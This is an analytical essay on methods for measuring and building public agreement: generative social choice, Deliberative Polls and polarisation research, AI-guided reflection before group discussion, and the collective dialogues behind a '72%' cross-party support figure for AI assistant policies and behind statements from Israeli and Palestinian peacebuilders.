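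Balanced justified representation is a standard for assigning each participant to a statement. An assignment fails the standard if at least 1/*k* of the participants would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. The other statement can be any that someone might write, including one nobody has thought of yet.

The procedure first looks for the statement that a group of the required size would rate most highly, measured by the lowest rating in the group. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate always meets the standard if the model can predict ratings perfectly and find the best statement each time.

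Real models do neither. In a survey of 100 US residents about abortion, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted people's ratings with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale and put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time. The procedure produced five statements from these people's answers. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

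A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Testing on a new sample makes this result more convincing. But a slate that GPT-4o wrote directly from the survey answers, without the procedure, scored 78. Most of the success may have come from the model and from having five statements to choose from.

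The procedure did seem to represent people more evenly. A slate would fail the standard only if at least 20 people shared a complaint about it. The researchers checked each slate for groups who would prefer a statement from the other slate. The largest group they found had five people with a complaint about the researchers' slate, compared with nine for GPT-4o's. This check cannot rule out a larger group that would prefer a statement on neither slate.

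In the sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculate that if the model's predicted ratings can be off by one point, a group may end up with statements two points worse than the perfect procedure would allow, and that no method can guarantee better. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a view held by 90% of people gets 90% of the words. Their system produced fewer violations than four alternatives on drug reviews and on comments from Bowling Green. However, GPT-4o supplied the ratings as well as the statements, so the result is weak evidence of whether the reviewers themselves would have felt represented.

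Fish and colleagues suggest checking the slate with participants' votes instead of a model's predictions. Participants would vote on the slate and one another's statements, and organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a large enough group with a complaint.

A slate can show a legislature what the public thinks, but a legislature cannot enact five conflicting positions on abortion. The veto core gives it one statement to act on, though perhaps one that few people like. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* combines the two approaches by extending the right to block from single winners to whole committees. This could help when organisers want several statements but none that a minority finds intolerable.

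### Reporting that people disagree

A system can also report that it found no agreement. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) criticises policy tools that deliver a single consensus when the people affected have conflicting interests. Its system creates AI agents, each with a demographic identity and a set of values, and has them debate a policy. An objection must quote the argument it targets, and counts as conceded if nobody answers it. A proposal survives only if the agents resolve the arguments against it. If they cannot, the system reports the disagreement as its finding, with the reasons for each position and its likely effects under several systems of values.

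KITA AI's agents are language models, and the paper describes no test against the opinions of real people. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that nobody should treat KITA AI's output as a public consultation. A group missing from the list of agents cannot object, so the list matters as much here as the supply of statements does for the veto core. But a real consultation could use the same format and publish any unresolved objections alongside the winning statement.

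## Whether deliberation brings opposed opinions closer

Scoring and voting rules work with the opinions people already hold, whereas deliberation can change them. Its supporters often hope it will bring opposing sides closer. Studies of whether it does have produced mixed results, partly because they measure different things and partly because researchers use "deliberation" for everything from a 40-minute classroom discussion to a citizens' assembly lasting several weekends.

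### Ways to measure disagreement

There are at least five things a researcher could compare before and after a discussion:

- the distance between group means, such as the gap between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's
- the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean, whatever group they belong to
- the share at the extremes, meaning people who choose either end of the scale
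- feeling-thermometer ratings of the other side, which measure dislike and not disagreement over policy
- meta-consensus, or agreement on what the dispute is about, which researchers could estimate by counting how many people's preferences fit along the same line of options.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose four Democrats and four Republicans rate a policy from 0 to 10, then discuss it and rate it again:

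| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' ratings | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 10, 8, 4, 2 |
| Republicans' ratings | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8, 6, 2, 0 |
| Distance between means | 4 | 2 |
| Variance | 4 | 11 |
| Share at 0 or 10 | 0% | 25% |

The distance between the parties has halved, and party now predicts a person's opinion less well, so an organiser could truthfully report that discussion reduced partisan polarisation. But the group as a whole disagrees more than it did. The variance has almost tripled, and two of the eight people are now at an extreme.

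### How a Deliberative Poll works

Much of the best evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, the weekend events that survey a random sample before and after discussion. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample, stratified to resemble the population, and survey its opinions.
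2. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials, which give the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The researchers assign participants at random to small groups. Moderators make sure that the group covers both sides' arguments, and they keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
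5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without seeing the briefing or joining the discussions.

Participants do not vote on the proposals, even by a show of hands, and the groups do not have to reach a decision, whereas citizens' assemblies usually have to agree on recommendations. Posting people the briefing may not replace the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier trials in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

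### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered US voters met in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. Over a long weekend they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions.

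Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme position. The table gives the average ratings for four of them, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
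| Continue protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62% to 21%. But the parties did not usually move towards each other. On refugees, both moved in the same direction and Republicans moved further. On the bonds, the gap narrowed because Democrats stopped supporting an idea that one of their presidential candidates was promoting. On the Green New Deal, the gap widened slightly.

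The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these as significant. One of the 19 is a proposal to rejoin a Pacific trade agreement, on which the gap hardly shrank but the average Republican moved from opposition to support. The count rises to 20 after comparison with the control group. Among the 21 less polarised proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five, so the method seems to work best where the partisan gap is large.

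People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved closer together on all 26 proposals, and on every proposal they moved significantly further than the control group. The comparison is needed because someone at 10 can only stay there or go down, so answering a little inconsistently can look like moderation, and this would affect the control group too.

Participants also came to dislike the other party less. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 out of 100, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. Participants' ratings of the other party were still well below the neutral point of 50. Fishkin and colleagues explain the rise with the contact hypothesis, which holds that prejudice falls when members of two groups meet as equals and cooperate on a shared task with institutional support. Writing questions for the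 experts gave participants such a task.

### How long the changes lasted

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups ten months later, in July 2020. It averages each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend but was back at 4.0 by the follow-up. On the economy, it rose from 4.3 to 4.8 and then returned to 4.3. Compared with the control group, deliberation appeared to have no long-term effect on participants' policy views, and most of their extra warmth towards the other party had also faded.

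Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for public consultation, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is a fair argument for using a Deliberative Poll to advise on a decision, but a weak one for using it to reduce divisions in a country, at least when participants go straight home to a presidential campaign.

A difference in voting intentions did last. Just before the November 2020 election, 60% of participants intended to vote for Biden and 31% for Trump, compared with 45% and 41% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, gained political knowledge and had more confidence in their own opinions. But the participants were already better educated than the control group at the start, and 0.33 points more liberal on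 the policy score. A statistical model that allowed for such differences still underestimated Biden's support among participants with moderately liberal views, so the weekend may well have influenced votes. Even so, a swing towards one candidate is not evidence that the two parties' supporters ended up closer together.

### When discussion makes groups more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarisation" predicts that people who discuss an issue will tend to end up further in the direction their group already leaned. For example, five people whose support for a policy averages 7 out of 10 might average 9 after discussing it.

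Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes of group polarisation that Sunstein identified. The first is an imbalance in the argument pool. A group that leans one way will think of more arguments for that side, so its members mostly hear reasons to move further in that direction. The second is social comparison, in which people adjust their positions to keep up with those around them.

Polarisation in this sense means that a whole group moves towards one extreme. The five people might agree more with one another, which lowers the variance within the group, while moving further from their opponents. Some of the conflict in the research arises because studies use different meanings of polarisation. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a systematic review of 80 studies, includes 53 on polarisation of ideas. Of these, 27 looked at whether a group moved towards one extreme and 19 at whether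 it split into opposing camps.

Across the whole review, 31 studies found that discussion reduced polarisation and 29 found that it increased it. Dislike seems easier to reduce than disagreement: 54% of the studies of affective polarisation reported a decrease, compared with 34% of those on ideas. The results also varied with how the researchers organised the discussion:

| Type of discussion | Studies | Polarisation rose | Polarisation fell |
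|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

The remaining studies in each row were inconclusive. On this evidence, mixed membership and facilitation both seem to matter a great deal, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Political scientists tend to use mixed, facilitated groups with briefing materials, while social psychologists more often study short discussions without them. Political scientists also tend to expect deliberation to reduce polarisation, while psychologists tend to expect it to increase polarisation. In the review, 59% of the political science studies found a decrease, against 16% of those in social psychology. This may be because journals in each field preferred the results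 their readers expected. The percentages also count every study equally, whatever its size or quality.

Random assignment gives a better test of the effect of a group's membership, because some groups will lean further to one side than others by chance. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* used random assignment in a field experiment on US fiscal policy, and its results did not fit Sunstein's law. *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026) tested the argument-pool explanation directly, using transcripts of an online Deliberative Poll of young Americans. Across 453 combinations of group and issue, a group's initial make-up did not predict an imbalance in its members' arguments or a move towards the extreme.

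So a lopsided group need not become more extreme if it has a balanced briefing and a structured discussion. But who is in the group may still matter, because these experiments split diverse samples at random, and few groups formed that way are as one-sided as a party meeting or a partisan Facebook page. Sunstein worried most about groups like those.

There is less evidence on the effect of avoiding a vote. Fishkin and colleagues expect confidential questionnaires to weaken social comparison, since nobody has to reveal a final position, but America in One Room had no comparison group that voted openly. *Deliberation in group decisions* describes an experiment in which like-minded and mixed groups decided, by either median vote or unanimity, how to share money with someone who had no say. Discussion made people's choices more moderate in every condition. That counts against the idea that like-minded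 groups always become extreme, but the experiment had no groups that avoided a vote altogether. It is also easier to become more moderate about sharing money than about abortion, because most people recognise an equal split as fair.

### Convergence without discussion

*Beyond Polarization* compares deliberators with control groups in two large online Deliberative Polls that Meta helped to run. The first, in 2022, covered the metaverse and had 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls across 32 countries. The second, in 2023, covered generative AI and had 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls across four countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to only answer the two surveys.

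| | Questions | Variance rose | Median change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, deliberators | 71 | 28 | −4.0% |
| 2022, controls | 71 | 2 | −6.8% |
| 2023, deliberators | 44 | 4 | −9.3% |
| 2023, controls | 44 | 1 | −5.8% |

The controls converged on almost every question without reading or discussing anything. Answering a survey a second time seems to be enough, perhaps because people have had time to think or because some of their first answers were careless. In 2022, disagreement among the deliberators fell on 43 of 71 questions, but it would probably have fallen more without the discussions. If the organisers had surveyed only the deliberators, they could have credited the discussions with the fall. In 2023, however, deliberation added to the convergence.

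The same problem affects claims that people with strong views softened. In both polls, people whose first ratings were high or low tended to move toward the middle. The correlation between the first rating and the size of this movement was 0.59 for deliberators and 0.58 for controls in 2022, and 0.56 and 0.53 in 2023. Deliberation therefore added only a little to a pattern that was already strong. According to *Beyond Polarization*, purely random answers would produce a correlation of 0.71.

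A more consistent difference was that deliberators changed places with one another more often than controls did. For every pair of people, the researchers checked whether the one who gave the higher rating before still did so afterwards. On the median question, about 62% of pairs kept their order among deliberators and 65% among controls in 2022, and 66% and 69% in 2023. The gap was small, but it appeared on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. If discussion only pulled everyone towards the average by the same proportion, nobody would change places.

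### Reflecting with a chatbot before the discussion

The quality of deliberation can also improve without changing how much people disagree. Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, compared 22 mini-publics, which are groups of citizens recruited to deliberate on an issue. They found that participants' reasoning improved in the groups that combined early group-building activities with long deliberation.

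An experiment published in October 2026 tried to improve discussions in much less time. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 391 groups of three people in the US (1,173 people in all), each of which discussed one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Everyone read a neutral introduction and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

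- talking to an AI chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew or were assuming, and how an opponent might reason
- writing answers to similar questions without the chatbot
- watching an unrelated video.

The groups then discussed their policy by text chat. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the chatbot did not propose a common position or take part in the discussion. A language model scored each relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, a standard measure whose criteria include justified arguments, respect for opponents and attempts to build consensus.

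Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. Written reflection by itself made no detectable difference to the discussion. The chatbot's benefit came from groups whose members started on opposing sides, where its advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations. In one-sided groups, the three activities led to similar scores.

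One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4, served as both the chatbot and the main judge, so it might have given higher scores to a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model and, for 108 messages, with human judgements. They found good agreement, which makes serious bias less likely.

Better discussion did not lead to larger changes of opinion. From start to finish, people moved an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with written reflection and 0.79 with the video. The chatbot mainly changed the timing, with its users shifting more before the discussion and less during it. They also reported slightly more empathy for opponents than people who had reflected in writing, but after the discussion the three groups gave similar answers on most questions.

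The distance between each group's two most opposed members fell during the discussion by 0.56 points in chatbot groups, 0.45 in written-reflection groups and 0.37 in video groups. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to reach a deeper consensus. The evidence for this is weak, because even if each fall is statistically significant, the differences between them may not be. The falls are also measured from the end of the reflection stage, so they leave out any earlier widening or narrowing. Written reflection, for instance, left people with more extreme views than the video did. Because every group had a discussion, the experiment can't show how much opinions would have narrowed if people had only answered the survey again.

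### Other explanations for convergence

A control group that answers the same surveys at the same times accounts for several other influences, including news events and answering twice. It doesn't rule out causes that come with attending the event, such as conformity or a wish to please the organisers.

Conformity means adopting the majority's view to fit in, without being persuaded. Confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform but do not remove it. *Beyond Polarization* also analyses a 2021 Deliberative Poll of people from 38 US colleges and universities, which provides some evidence against simple conformity. The more support members expressed for a proposal, the more their group's average opinion moved in its favour, even among people who said nothing on the subject. This link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes, whereas conformity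 should depend on how many people take a side, not on how they justify it. The result is only a correlation, though, and some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then argued for their new position.

Participants may also give the answers they think the organisers want. The systematic review raises this as a possible reason for the better results of facilitated groups, since facilitators might convey the researchers' expectations. More than 90% of participants in America in One Room strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but people can work out the purpose of an event without a moderator's hints. Thermometer ratings seem especially vulnerable, because after a weekend of civil conversation the gracious answer is obvious. A stronger test would give the control group an equally pleasant weekend on an unrelated subject. The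 video in Li and colleagues' experiment did this on a small scale for the reflection stage.

Dropout can make opinions appear to converge if the people who most dislike the process leave before the final survey. In America in One Room, all but three of the 526 participants finished the weekend. By October 2020, 463 participants (88%) and 710 controls (84%) were still answering surveys, and the differences between the two groups in age, education and party had hardly changed. In the chatbot experiment, 1,465 people enrolled and 1,173 ended up in groups where everyone finished, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three activities. Equal dropout rates make this bias less likely but don't rule it out, since stubborn people could leave one activity while an equal number of bored people leave another.

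## Where the 72% figure comes from

The claim that guidelines for AI assistants had "over 72% support" among Democrats, Independents and Republicans comes from OpenAI's January 2024 report on its grant program. OpenAI took the number from the 2023 paper by Konya and colleagues, who wrote "72%+". Their version is slightly more accurate, because two of the nine party results rounded to exactly 72%.

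Konya and colleagues ran the same process three times, producing policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans recruited through the survey website Prolific.

### From open questions to a final vote

The process is a series of collective dialogues, which are online exchanges between a moderator and a large group. The moderator asks an open question, and participants type their answers and then vote on one another's. Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, calls this "generative voting", because the group supplies both the options and the votes. The process uses Remesh, a platform similar to Polis, except that a moderator can teach participants about the issue first and ask a planned series of questions. Konya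 works for the company that runs Remesh.

Each run had five main steps:

1. In the first dialogue, 250 to 300 people read about the issue, weighed some of the trade-offs and suggested how an AI assistant should behave.
2. Software selected the answers with the best lowest-group support across demographic segments.
3. GPT-4 turned these answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers picked 7 to 15 of them.
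4. Experts suggested changes to the draft. Another 250 to 300 people then reviewed it in a second dialogue and gave reasons for and against supporting it, and the organisers revised it again.
5. A further 1,000 people read the final policy and a selection of these reasons, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

The 72% comes from the fifth step. These voters had read an introduction to the subject and the arguments on both sides, but the outline of their session includes no discussion. They were better informed than respondents to an ordinary poll but had done much less than the members of a citizens' assembly.

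### Predicting the votes people did not cast

In a group of 300, nobody has time to vote on all 300 answers to every question. Each run collected about 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or at most 20 votes per answer on average. Republicans made up about a quarter of the participants, so they would have cast around five of those 20. Five votes are too few to estimate a party's support, so Remesh uses a method called elicitation inference to predict how the participants who didn't vote on an answer would have voted.

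Elicitation inference makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas Polis fills blanks with averages. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, by Konya, Qiu and colleagues, describes a system that combines a language model with a latent factor model. The latent factor model estimates people's hidden positions from their votes, much as Community Notes does with its viewpoint axis. The language model adds information about what the answers mean. For example, if someone has agreed that an assistant should cite reputable sources, the system could predict that they would also want links to medical journals.

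The savings are calculated as *NK*/*n*, where *N* is the number of people, *K* the number of answers and *n* the number of votes collected. With 300 people, 300 answers and 6,000 votes, the result is 90,000/6,000 = 15, so the completed table has 15 cells for every vote collected. The savings are useful only if the predictions that fill the remaining cells are accurate.

Two estimates from the vaccine dialogue give some reason for caution. Of 273 participants, an estimated 55% agreed that an assistant should give people all the available information and refer them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an estimated 55% agreed that it should "steer clear of the topic all together". If both estimates are right, at least 10% of participants agreed with both answers. People sometimes vote carelessly, but the model may also have had too little information to distinguish supporters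 of one answer from supporters of the other.

Prediction errors at this stage could have affected the 72% only indirectly, by changing which answers GPT-4 received, because the people in the final vote judged the policies themselves.

### From a popular answer to a clause

GPT-4 summarised the ideas in the selected answers and wrote clauses from them. To rank the clauses, the software found the answer that best supported each one, and GPT-4 scored how strongly that answer implied the clause, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The clause's justification score is this number multiplied by the answer's level of support in the group that supported it least.

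Konya and colleagues give the example of a clause telling assistants to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The answer used to justify it had support of 0.6 in the group that supported it least, and GPT-4 scored the connection between the answer and the clause at 0.8, so the justification score was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This doesn't mean that 48% of people supported the clause, since nobody had voted on it yet. A loosely worded clause based on a popular answer can get the same score as a faithful clause based on a less popular one. For example, a connection score of 0.6 and support of 0.8 would also give 0.48.

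The 0.8 looks too high here. The original answer was about users who clearly meant to make a health decision, and it recommended reputable sources and a professional's advice. GPT-4 dropped the condition about users' intentions and added the links and the peer-reviewed studies. The later votes were therefore an important check on whether people supported what GPT-4 wrote as well as what participants had originally said.

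The organisers and experts also had a large influence. The organisers chose the final set of clauses for coherence and variety as well as for their scores, and they found the experts through their own networks. One doctor asked them to define "trusted sources" in the medical policy, so they added a ranking, from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. The ranking made the policy clearer but also gave people something specific to disagree with. In the final vote, 64% supported that clause, the second-lowest result in the medical policy.

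### What the final votes showed

| Policy | Overall support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest segment | Single clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% | 64–95% |

The 72% is the lowest of the nine party results, not a threshold the policies had to reach. If the organisers had required 75% support in every party, only the policy on wars and conflicts would have passed.

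Other divisions sometimes mattered more than party. Konya and colleagues checked 19 overlapping segments, defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. On medical advice, four segments tied for the lowest support at 70%: women, Black participants, non-religious people and those with no more than a high school education. Men were ten points more supportive than women, while the largest gap between parties was six points. On vaccine information, Republicans were the least supportive segment, 15 points below Democrats. All these percentages have margins of error. The participants were also more enthusiastic about AI than the general public, so support in the wider population may be lower.

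People who did not support a policy could be unsure about it rather than against it. Konya and colleagues break down the answers on medical advice by respondents' attitudes to AI. Combining the groups gives about 75% in favour, 13% unsure and 12% against.

The party figures are for whole policies, and some individual clauses had less support. Six of the 38 clauses in the three policies had less than 72% overall support, so support within at least one party must have been below 72% for each of those six. People can accept a policy while disliking part of it.

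Some of the least popular clauses dealt with the most important choices. The lowest result, 63%, was for a clause under which assistants would answer general medical questions with a range of scientific information, and would not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. Such a rule would greatly affect what a medical chatbot does. In the vaccine policy, the least popular clause (64%) was that assistants should present evidence from different perspectives, without claiming a definitive answer, when there is no medical consensus.

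Other clauses were easier to accept. In the vaccine policy, 94% supported always suggesting that users consult a medical professional. All three policies also began with a promise of regular updates, which averaged 85% support but doesn't specify how an assistant should behave today. Some restrictive clauses were popular too, such as one saying that assistants should refuse to share information on weapons manufacturing or combat tactics when it could be used to hurt people, which 90% supported.

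The vaccine result is especially easy to misread because the policy concerns how an assistant should talk about vaccines, including which sources to trust and how to discuss possible harms. It doesn't address whether governments or employers should require vaccination. Someone who opposes vaccine mandates and someone who supports them could both want an assistant to cite its sources. Agreement on how an assistant should talk about vaccines is useful to an AI company, but it is not evidence that Democrats and Republicans agree about vaccine policy.

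### Why support rose during the vote

Konya and colleagues asked people in the final dialogues whether they supported the policy before and after they rated its clauses, and support rose every time. According to the session outline, the overall vote came after the clause votes, so the published percentages are probably the later, higher ones.

The paper treats the increase as basic evidence of deliberation, since participants updated their views. That could be right, because people who went through the policy clause by clause may have understood it better or found it more reasonable than they first thought.

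But the increase could also have come from people wanting to be consistent. Someone who has just approved ten of eleven clauses may find it awkward to reject the whole policy. Being asked the same question twice can also change people's answers, as the control groups in the large online Deliberative Polls showed. Konya and colleagues had no control group. An organiser could separate these explanations by asking everyone about the policy twice and randomly assigning people to either rate the clauses or just reread them in between.

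Whichever explanation is right, a pollster who showed people the policy once and immediately asked for their opinion would probably have found less support.

### People who opposed any restriction

In every session of this project, some participants objected, "no matter what", to restricting AI assistants' answers. OpenAI does not say how many.

Revising the policy was unlikely to win these people over. Konya and colleagues suggest that organisers can find out why people do not support a draft and adjust it to address their concerns. That works for someone who dislikes a particular rule about sources, but someone who objects to restrictions in general would want to remove entire clauses, including some of the most popular ones.

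Lowest-group support could not protect these people either, because they were not a demographic segment. Konya and colleagues note that organisers could use opinion groups instead. If enough people opposed restrictions, they might then have appeared as a group of their own, and their low support would have pushed restrictive proposals down the ranking. They would have had more influence, but the organisers might not have found any consensus on harmful requests.

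### The method among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Other organisations have also used collective dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* use Remesh to gather regular public input on AI from around the world, and the United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the platform, including in Libya, Yemen and Iraq. *Chain of Alignment*, a 2024 follow-up on AI models, reports that at least 96% of the US public supported the resulting objectives, with a margin of error of two points. That is much higher support than in the original study, but these people were endorsing broad objectives, and experts then worked out the detailed rules.

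*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes four rounds of dialogue held between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organisations, and divided participants into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

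Trust was so low that each group first held its own dialogue. Around 100 people took part across the three dialogues. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers wanted the more powerful side to begin without any reassurance from the others. Each group discussed its values, its hopes for the future and its "red lines", meaning behaviour it would not accept from the other side or from its own members. Some red lines matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said that they would not themselves talk of deporting Palestinians.

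Israeli Jews had set a red line against any justification of the 7 October attack, and some of the people reviewing the results worried that this would also prevent anyone from discussing why it had happened. The reviewers agreed to distinguish a justification, which claims that an act was morally right, from an explanation of its causes. The organisers could then rule out justifications and still allow explanations.

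About 120 people from all three groups joined the final dialogue, which took place in Hebrew, Arabic and English with machine translation. The organisers again used GPT-4 to draft group statements from the answers, but they changed the method in two important ways.

The organisers first changed how they selected answers. With many segments, a wrong prediction about just one can eliminate an answer that would appeal to all sides. They therefore kept any answer that had enough support from the least supportive group or did well under a version of the Community Notes formula.

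They also asked every participant to vote on every final statement and calculated the results without predicting any votes, because in such a tense setting people needed to be able to check that the software had not biased the outcome. Participants rated their agreement with the statements and ranked them. In the ranking score below, first place earns 1 point, second place ½, third place ⅓ and so on, and each of the three groups counts equally. In the instant run-off, the statement with the fewest first choices drops out each round.

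| Demand to world leaders | Lowest-group support | Ranking score | Place in instant run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 | 2 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 | 5 |

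Levels of agreement alone would not have shown the participants' priorities. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages had only the fourth-highest support, but its ranking score was far ahead of the others. Its score of 0.88 means that at least about three quarters of participants, with the groups weighted equally, ranked it first. The order of the other demands depends on the voting rule. Recognising both sides' trauma came second in the instant run-off but had the lowest ranking score, perhaps because some people ranked it high and many others ranked it low.

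The organisers also published five messages to people living in the region. Support in the least supportive group ranged from 84% for the one demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion to 96% for the one recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

These results are higher than the 70–75% for the AI policies, but they don't show that the method had improved. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and they voted on single sentences instead of long policies. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study and warn against treating its findings as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. At least 92% of each group agreed that people must pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) found that only 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority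 in July 2026. The questions differ and were asked two years apart, but the gap is too large for us to assume that the wider public would have voted like the peacebuilders.

Konya and colleagues published only the joint statements intended for outside audiences. They withheld separate results for each group because they feared that someone might use them to stir up division. This was a sensible precaution during a war, but 84% is therefore only the lowest result among the published statements, and the participants may have considered others that scored lower.

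ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports that Israeli Jews emphasised relationships and trauma more, while Palestinians focused on justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also disagreed about strategy. When they had to choose, 53% preferred to pressure leaders and 42% preferred to build public support first. ALLMEP argues that peacebuilders can do both, which is reasonable, but an organisation with a limited budget would still have to decide which to fund.

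Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people usually agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. Dong and colleagues found no strong advantage for ambiguous statements in their Polis data, but a clear statement can still commit people to very little. Of the ten statements published here, the call to end occupation and settlement expansion was among the most specific and had the lowest support. The statement on a ceasefire and hostage release was also specific, but had 92% support. None of the ten sets out borders, security arrangements or the other terms that a peace agreement would need.

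The statements were nevertheless useful for advocacy. The organisers combined the five demands into a joint letter that ALLMEP could use in its work with governments. In June 2025, ALLMEP ran another dialogue and poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, according to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*. ALLMEP's *Amidst regional escalation civil society took center stage in Paris* reports that peacebuilders' contributions through the project fed into a call to action, which the network delivered to France's foreign minister and President Macron. A sample representative of either public matters less for this purpose, because the peacebuilders were speaking for themselves.

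## How agreement levels are set and compared

Percentages are an unreliable way to rank projects. The AI policies had at least 72% support in every party, the peacebuilders' statements had at least 84% in every group, and two other projects reported figures of 80% and 93%, but the organisers counted different things. Even where the definitions match, chance can produce a gap of several points.

### What has to match

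Two percentages are comparable only if these questions have the same answers for both:

- Does the denominator include people who passed or were unsure?
- Which points on a rating scale count as agreement?
- Does the figure cover everyone, or only the least supportive group?
- Did people cast all the votes, or did software predict some of them?
- Did people vote before or after reading about the issue or discussing it?

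Leaving passes out of the count can turn minority support into a majority. At a conference in Oxford in March 2026, participants used Polis to vote on whether new AI data centres in Oxfordshire would create good jobs for local people. *Community Voices on AI* (Civic AI Conference, 2026) reports that 39% agreed, 25% disagreed and 36% passed. Without the passes, support is 39/64, or 61%. Leaving out the 13% of voters who were unsure about the AI policy on medical advice would similarly raise its support from 75% to about 86%.

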